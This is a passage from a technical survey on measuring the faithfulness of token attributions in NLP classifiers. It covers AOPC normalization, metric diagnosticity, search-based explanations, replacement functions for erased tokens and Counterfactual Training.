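The first two models are linear, so the correct score for each input is its weight. Erasing the inputs of $f_1$ in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, which averages 0.75. The same procedure on $f_2$ gives 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, and $f_2$ gets the higher average only because it relies mostly on one input.

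The other two models show the effect of interactions. In $f_3$ either member of a pair is enough, so the first erasure never changes anything and no ranking can score above 0.60. In $f_4$ erasing one member cancels the whole pair, so even the worst ranking scores 0.65, which is higher than the best possible score for $f_3$.

Edin and his co-authors propose to rescale each score between the two limits for that model and text:

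$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The worst possible ranking gets a normalized score of 0 and the best gets 1. For example, an attribution for $f_1$ that makes the small mistake of ranking $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$ produces drops of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, which give an AOPC of 0.725. An attribution for $f_2$ with the order $x_2, x_3, x_4, x_1$ puts an input worth 0.1 ahead of one worth 0.7. It produces drops of 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, which give the same AOPC. After normalization, the first attribution gets $(0.725 - 0.50)/0.25 = 0.90$ and the second gets $(0.725 - 0.35)/0.55 = 0.68$.

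Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. The exact version tries every order of erasure, or 120 orders for a five-word text and about 479 million for a 12-word text. The approximate version uses beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the $B$ best partial orders after each step. The search runs once for the highest score and once for the lowest. This takes on the order of $BN^2$ runs of the classifier for a text of $N$ tokens, while plain AOPC takes $N$. With $B = 5$ and BERT, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on one A100 graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

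A beam size of five was enough on most datasets, and on short texts it gave nearly the same rankings as the exact version. The exception was AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, where the limits settled only at a beam size of 1,000. According to the paper, this may be because some words in AG News matter only in combination, and a narrow search drops the right combinations too early.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public classifiers with 66 to 124 million parameters, which was small even in 2025, when the paper appeared. On short Yelp reviews, the highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

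They then ranked models and attribution methods by raw scores and by normalized scores and compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Order of models: comp. / suff. | Order of methods: comp. / suff. |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
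| SNLI | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.83 |

Normalization often changed the ranking of the models but mostly preserved the ranking of the methods. For one model and one text, it subtracts a constant and divides by another, so it cannot change which of two attributions scores higher. The ranking of the methods can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because normalization gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores.

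This criticism largely does not affect comparisons of gradients, attention and LIME within one ERASER dataset, but it invalidates comparisons between datasets. For example, gradients had a higher comprehensiveness on e-SNLI than on Movies, but this does not show that they were more faithful on e-SNLI. The same problem affects comparisons between two copies of a network trained from different random seeds. Edin and his co-authors list eleven papers from leading venues that compare AOPC across models. They did not rerun those studies, so the papers' conclusions may still be right, but the raw scores do not establish them.

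Large differences between models remain even after normalization. On Yelp reviews, DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution through the layers of a transformer, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT IMDB classifier and 0.44 for the RoBERTa IMDB classifier. The paper suggests that the RoBERTa classifier violates assumptions common to most attribution methods, such as independence between tokens. Nobody has yet tested this.

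### Telling attributions from random scores

Two erasure metrics can rank the same attribution best and worst. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) scored four attributions of the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was the worst of the four and one-at-a-time erasure the best by sufficiency, but they swapped places when the metric was the share of words that one must erase before the predicted class changes.

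To decide which metrics deserve trust, the paper defines diagnosticity. Let $u$ and $v$ be two attributions of the same text, and write $u \succ v$ if $u$ is in fact more faithful and $u \succ_F v$ if metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

is the probability that the metric picks the right one. Nobody knows for certain which attribution is more faithful, so Chan and his co-authors built pairs where the answer seemed safe. They drew a text from the test set, drew one of six ordinary attributions at random, and paired it with scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The six were LIME, one-at-a-time erasure, and two versions each of the gradient and IG, one reducing the vector to its mean and the other to its length. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (SST, IMDB and AG News) and two classifiers (BERT and a small convolutional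 network, or CNN).

The table gives the average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of classifier runs per text.

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop after erasing the top tokens, ERASER's levels | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Drop after keeping only the top tokens, ERASER's levels | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
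| Monotonicity | Correlation of scores with the probability as tokens are added, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | Correlation of scores with the drop from erasing each token alone | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of top tokens erased before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Decision flip, top token | Whether erasing the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

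Chan and colleagues recommend the ERASER metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and take five runs rather than one per token. The smaller number of runs is the stronger argument, because their lead over monotonicity is small. Each percentage is based on 8,000 pairs, so chance alone could shift it by about one point, and the top three metrics are less than a point apart on the CNN. Monotonicity came first on SST for both classifiers.

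The decision-flip metrics did worst on average over both classifiers, although on BERT alone the fraction-of-tokens version narrowly beat the correlation metric. The top-token version scored 8 per cent, far below the 50 per cent of a coin toss, mostly because of ties. The metric has only two values, and erasing one token rarely changes the predicted class, so both attributions in a pair usually get 0, which the calculation counts as a failure. The metric is therefore mostly uninformative, which is a different fault from preferring random scores. The fraction-of-tokens version is also weakened by its dependence on the model's bias towards particular classes. If the classifier assigns an empty text to the class it predicted for the full text, erasing tokens is less likely to change the class, whatever the attribution.

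All these percentages depend on the assumption that an ordinary attribution is more faithful than random scores. The argument for it is that LIME, gradients and the other methods derive their scores from the model, unlike random scoring. This is plausible on average, but erasure tests are meant to find out nearly the same thing, and gradients have done worse than a random ordering in some experiments. The paper proves that if the assumption fails with probability less than $\varepsilon$ for each pair, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent would allow errors larger than the gaps among the top three metrics. The pool of attributions may also favour some metrics, because LIME and one-at-a-time erasure are computed by removing words.

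For the same reason, a diagnosticity of 77 per cent could mean either that comprehensiveness ranks about a quarter of the pairs wrongly or that some of the ordinary attributions were no better than random. In both cases, a single text is a poor basis for judging an attribution, so testers need averages over many texts. Chan and his co-authors suggest repeating the study with a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose correct attribution is known.

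Zhou and Shah got a very different result for a metric closely related to monotonicity, the correlation between the probability and the order in which words are added. Random scores did best, at 0.599, against 0.468 for IG and 0.342 for LIME. They attribute this to words that are evidence against the predicted class. A signed attribution ranks these words lowest, so they are added first and lower the probability before the supporting words raise it again. A better ranking deepens this dip, so the probability rises less steadily. Chan and his co-authors correlate the probability with the scores themselves rather than their order, which may be why their version fared better.

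### Searching for the highest score

If a high score means a good attribution, we can look for one directly by searching for the ranking with the highest score. Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable when such a search is possible. For some metrics, the best attribution is known in advance. For instance, no attribution can beat one-at-a-time erasure on the correlation metric, because the metric compares an attribution's scores with the drops in the model's output when each token is erased, and one-at-a-time erasure uses those same drops as its scores.

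Finding the word ranking that gives the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires a search. Both metrics depend only on the ranking, but a 19-word sentence has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings. Because both are sums over successive erasures, a partial ranking can be scored. Zhou and Shah could therefore use beam search to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on one RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Edin and his co-authors later adopted the same search for their limits.

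With a beam of 100, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, a difference of 0.720. LIME, the best of the existing methods, had a difference of 0.649 and took 4.75 seconds per text. A beam of one, which takes the best next word at every step, had a difference of 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds. IG reached 71 per cent of the best comprehensiveness that the search found, compared with 44 per cent for the gradient score and 29 per cent for random scores.

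One reading of these results is that the metric itself supplies the best explanation. Zhou and Shah hold this view and recommend the search to practitioners. The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. They tested the objection in several ways:

- On metrics that the search had not optimized, its ranking did well. It needed to erase 25.2 per cent of the words to change the predicted class, the lowest share of any method (LIME needed 28.1 and IG 39.6). It came slightly behind LIME and one-at-a-time erasure on how often erasing the top word changes the class.
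- The search might exploit odd reactions of the classifier to particular fragments. In that case, small changes to the ranking should ruin the score. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, the searched ranking lost quality slightly faster than the others but stayed at or near the top.
- They compared attributions with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, on the assumption that a sentiment classifier mostly relies on such words. The searched ranking agreed with the ratings better than any method except LIME.

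This is decent evidence that the search does not merely exploit the exact formula. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the other metrics also erase words and observe the same classifier, and the comparison with human ratings measures plausibility unless the assumption behind it holds. On classifiers with planted shortcuts, where the correct answer is known, the searched ranking did not always win. Zhou and Shah's own conclusion is that researchers should judge explanations by practical benefits, such as whether they help a person to find a spurious correlation. (Parallel Local Search, which Hase and his co-authors had proposed in 2021, likewise searches for tokens that optimize an erasure metric.)

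The other reading is that a method can score well because it is fitted to the metric. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, argue for this reading by changing the model while keeping the attributions the same. They trained a second BERT network, a detector, to recognize whether an input is a full text, only its top-scoring tokens, or the text without those tokens. The detector also infers the class that was originally predicted. The ordinary classifier handles full texts. When the input contains only the top tokens, the combined system outputs a probability of 1 for the inferred class, and when those tokens are missing it outputs 0.

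The detector recognized 99 per cent of full texts, so the predictions and attributions that a user would see hardly changed. But comprehensiveness, measured with the top 10 per cent of tokens, rose on Movies from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.26 to 0.83 for IG. On BoolQ, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65 for random token scores, while LIME on the unmodified classifier reached only 0.09. Sufficiency improved less, partly because the classifiers were often already confident when given only the top tokens.

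Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks. Their construction is deliberately adversarial, and it does not show that ordinary classifiers behave this way. Each inflated score also belongs to a different combined system, so comparing it with LIME's score on the original classifier compares different models, which Edin's results already rule out. But the experiment establishes that a model's behaviour on erased texts can differ completely from its behaviour on full ones.

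If the goal is to find which words to delete in order to change the output, the best-scoring ranking is the answer by definition, and a gradient method approximates it with less computation. A high score is evidence that a ranking reflects how the model processed the full text only to the extent that the model treats fragments as it treats whole texts.

### Adversarial sensitivity

One way to avoid fragments is to compare two complete texts. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use adversarial examples, which are slightly altered texts that receive a different prediction. They argue that the model must have reasoned differently about the two texts, so a faithful method should give them different attributions. They measure the difference as

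$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a rank correlation that can handle texts with partly different tokens. The distance $d$ is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for exactly reversed ones, and higher counts as better.

Three attacks were used to alter the texts: replacing words with near-synonyms, introducing small misspellings, and changing details such as names, places and numbers. Altered texts were kept only if the classifier gave its new prediction a probability of at least 70 per cent. Changing names and numbers succeeded less often than the other two attacks. The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2. SHAP estimates a word's average contribution over many combinations of the other words. The IG row includes the final multiplication by the input, and the last row shows IG without it.

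| Attribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Distance: synonyms | Distance: misspellings | Distance: names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| IG | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| IG without multiplication | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

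LIME and SHAP do well on both kinds of test, but the results for the gradient methods differ. The plain gradient does moderately well on erasure but is by far the worst on adversarial sensitivity, while gradient-times-input does poorly on erasure and is close to the best on adversarial sensitivity. When Manna and Sett combined the three distances into one ranking, IG came first and the gradient last of six. In their combined erasure ranking, IG was third and the gradient fourth.

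Much of this disagreement may come from signs. For example, a linear classifier might add 2.0 for "superb", −1.5 for "dull" and −0.3 for "plot". The total is 0.2, so it predicts the positive class. Replacing "superb" with a synonym worth 1.6 changes the total to −0.2 and flips the prediction. Before the change, signed scores for the predicted class rank the words "superb", "plot", "dull". Afterward, the predicted class is negative, so every sign flips and the ranking reverses. The distance between the rankings is 1, even though the classifier treats each word almost exactly as before. An unsigned gradient score gives the same ranking both times, so its distance is 0.

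The measurements fit this explanation. Distances well above 0.5 mean that rankings tend to reverse, and on SST-2 all the signed methods except IG without multiplication had distances that high. AG News has four classes, so a new prediction need not reverse the evidence. Distances there were lower than on SST-2 for LIME, SHAP, IG and gradient-times-input, but higher for the plain gradient.

Random scores would also do better than the plain gradient on this test, because two unrelated rankings have an expected distance of 0.5. Manna and Sett present adversarial sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so they do not claim that it would expose random scores. The test also relies partly on erasure, since the synonym attack chooses which words to replace by deleting each one and observing the prediction. The gradient's low scores on this test are therefore little reason to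 reverse the order in which comprehensiveness ranks the methods.

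## Out-of-distribution text and the choice of replacement

Some classifiers keep their prediction, sometimes with even higher confidence, when almost all of the text is deleted. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using a method they call input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word, the one with the lowest gradient-times-input score, until any further deletion would have changed the prediction. They used a beam search to find the shortest fragments that kept the prediction.

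In one example from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the passage describes how Nikola Tesla used an investor's money. The model correctly answers "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question is cut to the single word "did" and the passage stays intact, the model gives the same answer with 0.91 confidence. On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words. In SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.50 words.

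Crowd workers' F1 score on SQuAD fell from 80.58 with the original questions to 31.72 with reduced questions, which had words removed. Other workers compared each reduced question with a version that had the same number of words removed at random, and they preferred the reduced question only 53.7 per cent of the time.

An attribution that ranked "did" first would do very well on sufficiency, scoring $0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13$ with one word kept, although that word is useless to a human reader. The attribution might still describe the model correctly. Feng and colleagues discuss a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, with a passage that names the practice grounds of both teams. Nobody can answer the question without the word "Broncos", but removing it barely changes the model's confidence. They blame the model, because it did not use the word and a low score for "Broncos"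 is therefore correct.

They trace the problem to overconfidence, because ordinary training never rewards a model for being unsure about a fragment. They therefore fine-tuned the models to spread probability evenly over the possible outputs for reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on fragments of the same length whose words were chosen at random did not help. The 2018 models predate BERT, so the exact lengths are weak evidence about current models.

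### Lost information or unfamiliar input

A classifier can also make the opposite error and change its prediction even though the remaining input contains enough evidence for the original one. Sundararajan and colleagues worried about this in 2017 but could not find an empirical test that separated the effects of unfamiliar inputs from those of a bad model or a bad attribution, so they derived IG from axioms instead.

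Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be for images. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with a constant value, the same network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. Networks trained from scratch on these altered images reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information. They concluded that a fair test must retrain the model after erasure, as their procedure ROAR does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still gives this reason for preferring tests that retrain.

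Hase, Xie and Bansal disagree with this diagnosis in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that replacing the tokens caused the drop in the tested model, because the tester changed nothing else. They grant that a model trained on erased texts might have responded differently, but it would have been another model.

Hooker and her co-authors argue for retraining with a toy experiment that arguably supports this reply. They fitted a linear model to data with 16 features, only four of which carried signal about the label. When they erased the other 12 first, the fitted model's accuracy fell quickly. They call this a failure of the test, since a ranking with the uninformative features at the top scores well. However, all 16 features share a noise term that is typically about ten times as strong as the signal. A least-squares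 fit can use the 12 features to cancel the noise in the other four, so erasing them makes this model less accurate. The test without retraining may therefore correctly measure what the model uses, which is what faithfulness concerns, and be wrong only about where the data hold information.

### The argument from seeds and priors

Hase and colleagues still think that testers should avoid out-of-distribution inputs, but for another reason. Their argument runs as follows:

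1. People expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat tokens as evidence for or against a class.
2. The attribution disappoints that expectation to the extent that it depends on anything else, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, or the model prior, which is what the designer's choices build in before any training.
3. Erased texts are unlike the texts on which the model was trained.
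4. On unfamiliar texts the model had no data to learn from, so the seed and the prior have more influence on its output.

Attributions and metrics computed from erased texts therefore do not mean what people take them to mean. The paper calls such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Its example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. The tester erases a word by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Because every text is one word, every erased text is just the mask token, and a word's importance is the probability the classifier outputs for that word minus the probability it outputs for the mask token. The mask token's probability affects every score, but the training data did not determine it, because the mask token never appears in the dictionary.

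Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that agree on every word in the dictionary, and both give "superb" a positive probability of 0.95. The first classifier happens to give the mask token a positive probability of 0.90, and the second gives it 0.20. Replacing "superb" with the mask token lowers the output by 0.05 in the first classifier and by 0.75 in the second. Someone who treats these drops as the importance of "superb" would conclude that only the second classifier relies on it much.

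The claim about what people expect is the least supported part of the argument. The paper cites no survey, and someone debugging a deployed classifier may want to know what that particular network does, whatever the reason. Seeds also affect behaviour on ordinary texts, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. If two runs learned to rely on different words, faithful attributions for them should differ. A narrower claim would be enough for the argument and much easier to accept: an attribution should not depend on behaviour that plays no part when the model reads real text.

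Erased texts vary in how unfamiliar they are. A hasty reviewer could write "Dull plot superb acting", but not a long review with half its words missing. The mask token is an intermediate case because it appears in BERT's pretraining, where the model learns to fill in masked words, but normally not in the data used to fine-tune BERT as a classifier. Hase and colleagues judge familiarity by the fine-tuning data, so they count the mask token as out-of-distribution.

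Evidence is mixed on whether training data determine how a model responds to erased texts. The detector experiment by Hsia and colleagues showed that ordinary data cannot determine a model's behaviour on fragments. But they built their system to exploit that freedom, and independently trained models may agree on fragments far more than they have to. Feng and colleagues used one model to produce 150 reduced SNLI inputs, and a model with a different architecture made the same prediction on 81.3 per cent of them. The two models shared training data, and SNLI is known to contain single words that give away the label, so at least some of the confidence in fragments seems to come from the data rather than from the random seed.

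Even where the seed matters, it need not favour one attribution over another. In the dictionary example, the arbitrary number for the mask token changes every attribution's score by the same amount. A comparison is misleading only if two attributions leave different fragments and the model happens to respond unusually to one of them. Averaging over many texts and several training runs should reduce such errors, so the argument is strongest against scores for a single text or a single model.

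### Five ways to erase a token

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, some replacement functions may be better than others. Hase and colleagues compared five, and the table shows what each does when the tester erases "superb" from "dull plot but superb acting".

| Replacement function | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | All the positions as before, but no other token can attend to "superb" |
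| Marginalize | Several complete reviews with generated words in the gap, whose predictions are combined according to how likely each word is |
| Mask token | The review with the mask token in place of "superb" |
| Slice Out (deletion) | "dull plot but acting", with "acting" one position further left |
| Zero vector | The review with an embedding of zeros in place of "superb" |

They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and on SST-2 (film-review sentences), with ten random seeds for each combination. They then erased 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. The choice of tokens did not depend on the replacement function, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar each function makes the text. For each text they drew ten random sets of tokens and took the majority prediction. Marginalizing took more than ten times as long as the other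 functions, so they drew only one set for it.

The attention mask and the mask token did best. With BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. With RoBERTa, it did so by up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token with BERT on SST-2. Marginalizing was often more than 10 points worse than the best function.

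These results are a good reason to avoid the zero vector, which leaves the same gaps in the same places as the mask token. They are weaker evidence against deletion and marginalizing. Deletion also removes information about where the gaps were, so unfamiliar input may not explain all of its loss in accuracy. Marginalizing was done without a majority vote to smooth out unlucky draws, and its fillers add new content. Filling a gap with "terrible" can turn a positive review into a natural-sounding negative one, and when 80 per cent of the words are missing, most of the text is invented. We should therefore expect low accuracy even if every filled-in text looks like training data. Accuracy also cannot be the only criterion, because a replacement function that failed to hide the erased words would score highest.

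Researchers still have not settled on one replacement function. Among recent tests on large language models, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses zero vectors, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with the padding token, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results depend on this choice and recommends comparing methods under identical perturbations. The BERT results show that accuracy can differ by 10 points between replacement functions when the erased tokens are the same, but they do not show which of these functions is best for large language models.

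### Counterfactual Training

The main remedy in Hase's paper is to make erased texts familiar. Counterfactual Training changes the fine-tuning of the classifier in four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled texts.
2. For each text, choose at random whether to keep 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, and then choose at random which ones.
3. Erase the remaining tokens with the replacement function that the later test will use.
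4. Add the erased copy to the batch with the original label, and train on both versions.

The result is a single classifier used for both the predictions and the erasure test, whereas ROAR trains new models for each attribution method. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, with results ranging from a gain of 0.06 points on FEVER to a loss of 1.46 on Evidence Inference. On erased texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points. In this comparison, which used BERT on SNLI and left out marginalizing, the differences between replacement functions almost disappeared. The largest difference that Hase and colleagues mention is 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80 per cent of the tokens erased.

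The training batch keeps the original label even when the remaining text no longer seems to fit it, so "Dull plot but acting" is still labeled positive. Hase and colleagues justify this by arguing that the input shows that tokens are missing, and the model should learn how likely each label is given the remaining evidence. If most texts that reduce to similar words are negative, the model will learn to predict that they are probably negative. This makes the erasure test easier to interpret, because a drop in the predicted probability now estimates how much the hidden tokens had added to the evidence.

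Training on erased text matches the test only approximately. The test removes the tokens that an attribution ranks highest, while training erases tokens at random and so rarely removes exactly those tokens. Comprehensiveness also keeps 50, 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the tokens, but the erased copies in training never keep more than 50. Hase and colleagues also tried training on erasures chosen by real attributions, but this took a lot of computation, the attributions kept changing as the model learned, and the metric scores sometimes resembled those of standard models. Hsia and colleagues have a more basic objection to such repairs: nobody has given a positive argument that the metrics become useful once the inputs are in-distribution.

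The next table shows how IG's scores changed from standard to Counterfactual-Trained BERT models, in percentage points of probability. Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness. The last two columns give the highest comprehensiveness of any method in the main comparison and IG's score as a share of it.

| Dataset | IG sufficiency | IG comprehensiveness | Highest comprehensiveness | IG's share |
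|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 43.76 → 32.91 | 34.01 → 43.22 | 87.95 → 86.18 | 39% → 50% |
| BoolQ | 20.78 → 9.05 | 16.80 → 12.20 | 72.78 → 47.80 | 23% → 26% |
| Evidence Inference | 1.22 → −2.98 | 26.51 → 20.87 | 56.31 → 38.71 | 47% → 54% |
| FEVER | 9.72 → 4.99 | 17.81 → 13.69 | 37.72 → 24.07 | 47% → 57% |
| MultiRC | 13.19 → 4.66 | 15.53 → 11.84 | 39.95 → 28.57 | 39% → 41% |

IG's sufficiency improved on all five datasets, while its comprehensiveness improved on SNLI and got worse on the other four. The drop does not show that IG became less faithful, because the standard and retrained classifiers are different models and their raw scores are not comparable. The highest comprehensiveness also fell on every dataset, since a model trained on text with gaps loses less confidence when a few tokens are removed. Relative to that maximum, IG's comprehensiveness improved on all five datasets.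 This correction is cruder than Edin's normalization because it ignores the lowest reachable score.

Hase and colleagues interpret the general fall in scores as support for their argument. On a standard model, it is easier to find sets of tokens whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or whose retention sends it to 1, partly because the resulting inputs are unfamiliar to the model. They therefore consider it a mistake to prefer standard models for seeming easier to explain. This advice is of little use to someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, since Counterfactual Training would produce a different classifier.

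Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes less computation and leaves the classifier unchanged. Some models drift towards particular classes when parts of the input are missing, and they measure this drift by comparing how often the model predicts each class on erased and on intact inputs. Their method, MCal, replaces the logit vector $z$ for an erased input with $Wz + b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that predictions on erased inputs agree with the model's own predictions on the intact ones. They tested it on medical images, tables and exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the exam questions. MCal often removed more of the drift than fine-tuning on erased inputs did, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial.

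This kind of drift may matter less than it seems when comparing attributions. Suppose a two-class model's logit for the negative class rises by the same amount on every text that has lost a fifth of its tokens. The drops will all be too large or too small, but correcting them won't change which attribution caused the larger drop on a given text. Only a response that varies from fragment to fragment can reverse that order. Sridhar and colleagues did find better sufficiency scores for LIME and SHAP on calibrated models, but they report that test for brain scans, not text.

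### Random Search and Parallel Local Search

Hase and colleagues report that most attribution methods, including IG, fail to beat Random Search consistently. Random Search draws many random sets of tokens of the required size, computes the metric for each and keeps the best one, using about 1,000 classifier runs per erasure level. A random ordering is only a single draw, so failing to beat Random Search does not mean that a method is no better than chance.

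In short texts, Random Search tries almost every possible choice of tokens. The SNLI texts average about 24 tokens, so keeping 5 per cent means keeping two after rounding up. There are only 276 such pairs, and 1,000 draws will include nearly all of them. On the 500 shortest SST-2 texts, an exhaustive search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.29 with standard models, compared with 56.11 for Random Search and 52.42 for LIME. A method that loses to Random Search on such texts has therefore fallen short of a near-optimal score. The paper gives no results for a random ordering, so it doesn't show whether IG did better than chance.

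Parallel Local Search (PLS) divides the same budget among ten parallel searches of 100 evaluations each. Each search starts from a random set of tokens, swaps one kept token for one erased token, and accepts the new set only if the metric improves. No search repeats a set that another has already tried. The advantage of PLS shows on longer texts. On BoolQ with standard models, PLS had a comprehensiveness of 72.78, against 55.78 for Random Search, 52.02 for LIME and 16.80 for IG. It was the only method that consistently beat Random Search.

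PLS chooses a separate set of tokens for each erasure level, so the tokens it keeps at 5 per cent need not be among those it keeps at 10 per cent. The beam search of Zhou and Shah, like IG and LIME, produces one ranking for all levels. When Hase and colleagues gave the search methods 250 evaluations per level instead of 1,000, search still did better in 15 of 24 comparisons, but LIME did better in eight.

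The paper also answers an objection to searching for explanations at all. De Cao and colleagues had described a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the prediction would return a single 8, although the model counts every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the objective, not the search, and that anyone who wants the tokens the model "used" should define that and search for it instead. They defend the search but concede that a set of tokens can score well on sufficiency without being the set the model used.

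Plain gradients did very badly in these experiments, with comprehensiveness between 1.52 and 7.08 for standard models on all six datasets. But the paper reduced each gradient vector to one number by adding up its entries, which gives neither of the two usual scores, the gradient score and gradient-times-input. The sum measures how fast the output changes when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and none of the five replacement functions changes an embedding that way. The result is a reason to avoid this sum, but it is not evidence about the two usual scores.

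### Matching IG's reference input to the erasure

IG's reference input also stands in for missing tokens. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study with image classifiers, points out that each choice of reference carries an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. A replacement function carries one too, and the two assumptions can conflict.

By completeness, the IG scores of a text add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. If the test replaces erased tokens with the mask token, and the reference $b$ has the mask token's embedding at every position that the test can erase, then $f(b)$ is the output at full erasure, where the deletion curve ends. IG then divides up the same total drop that the test measures. With a reference of zeros, IG divides up the drop to a different endpoint.

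A linear model shows that the ranking can change when IG's reference differs from the test's replacement. Let each token have an embedding with a single entry, let $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$, and let the text be $(3, 5)$. With zero as the reference, IG gives the tokens scores of 6 and 5, so the first ranks higher. Let the mask token's embedding be 2. Masking the first token lowers the output by $2 \times (3 - 2) = 2$, and masking the second lowers it by $5 - 2 = 3$, so the opposite ranking does better on the test. With the mask token as the reference, IG gives scores of 2 and 3, which add up to the drop from 11 to 6 when both tokens are masked.

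The guarantee covers only the total of the IG scores, so in a nonlinear model, matched scores need not predict the drop from erasing the top 5 or 20 per cent of the tokens. IG's path also passes through blended inputs in which every token is partly masked, while the test masks some tokens completely and leaves the others intact. Matching therefore removes one source of error but doesn't ensure a good score. It also gives IG an advantage over methods that represent absence differently, and a tester could choose the replacement that suits a favoured method.

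Hase and colleagues did not use the same replacement throughout. They used the mask token's embedding, repeated, as IG's reference because the mask token had done well in their comparison. But they erased tokens with the attention mask when training their Counterfactual-Trained models, and also in LIME and the search methods. Blocking attention to a token is not the same as giving it another embedding, so IG's scores added up to a drop that the test did not measure. Fine-tuning with blocked attention also did not train the models on mask tokens. This mismatch may explain some of the gap between IG and LIME, but the paper tried only one reference, so its results cannot show how much.

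A gradient can match the attention mask if it is taken with respect to the mask instead of the embeddings. Hase and colleagues' Taylor Search does this. It treats each token's mask value as a number between 0 and 1 and uses the gradient to estimate which swap of a kept and an erased token will improve the metric most. It beat IG on both metrics on all five datasets in the main comparison, with both standard and Counterfactual-Trained models. On SNLI with standard models, its comprehensiveness was 73.20 against IG's 34.01. But Taylor Search also checks candidates against the metric during its search, so the better match explains at most part of its lead.

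## Soft masking of token embeddings
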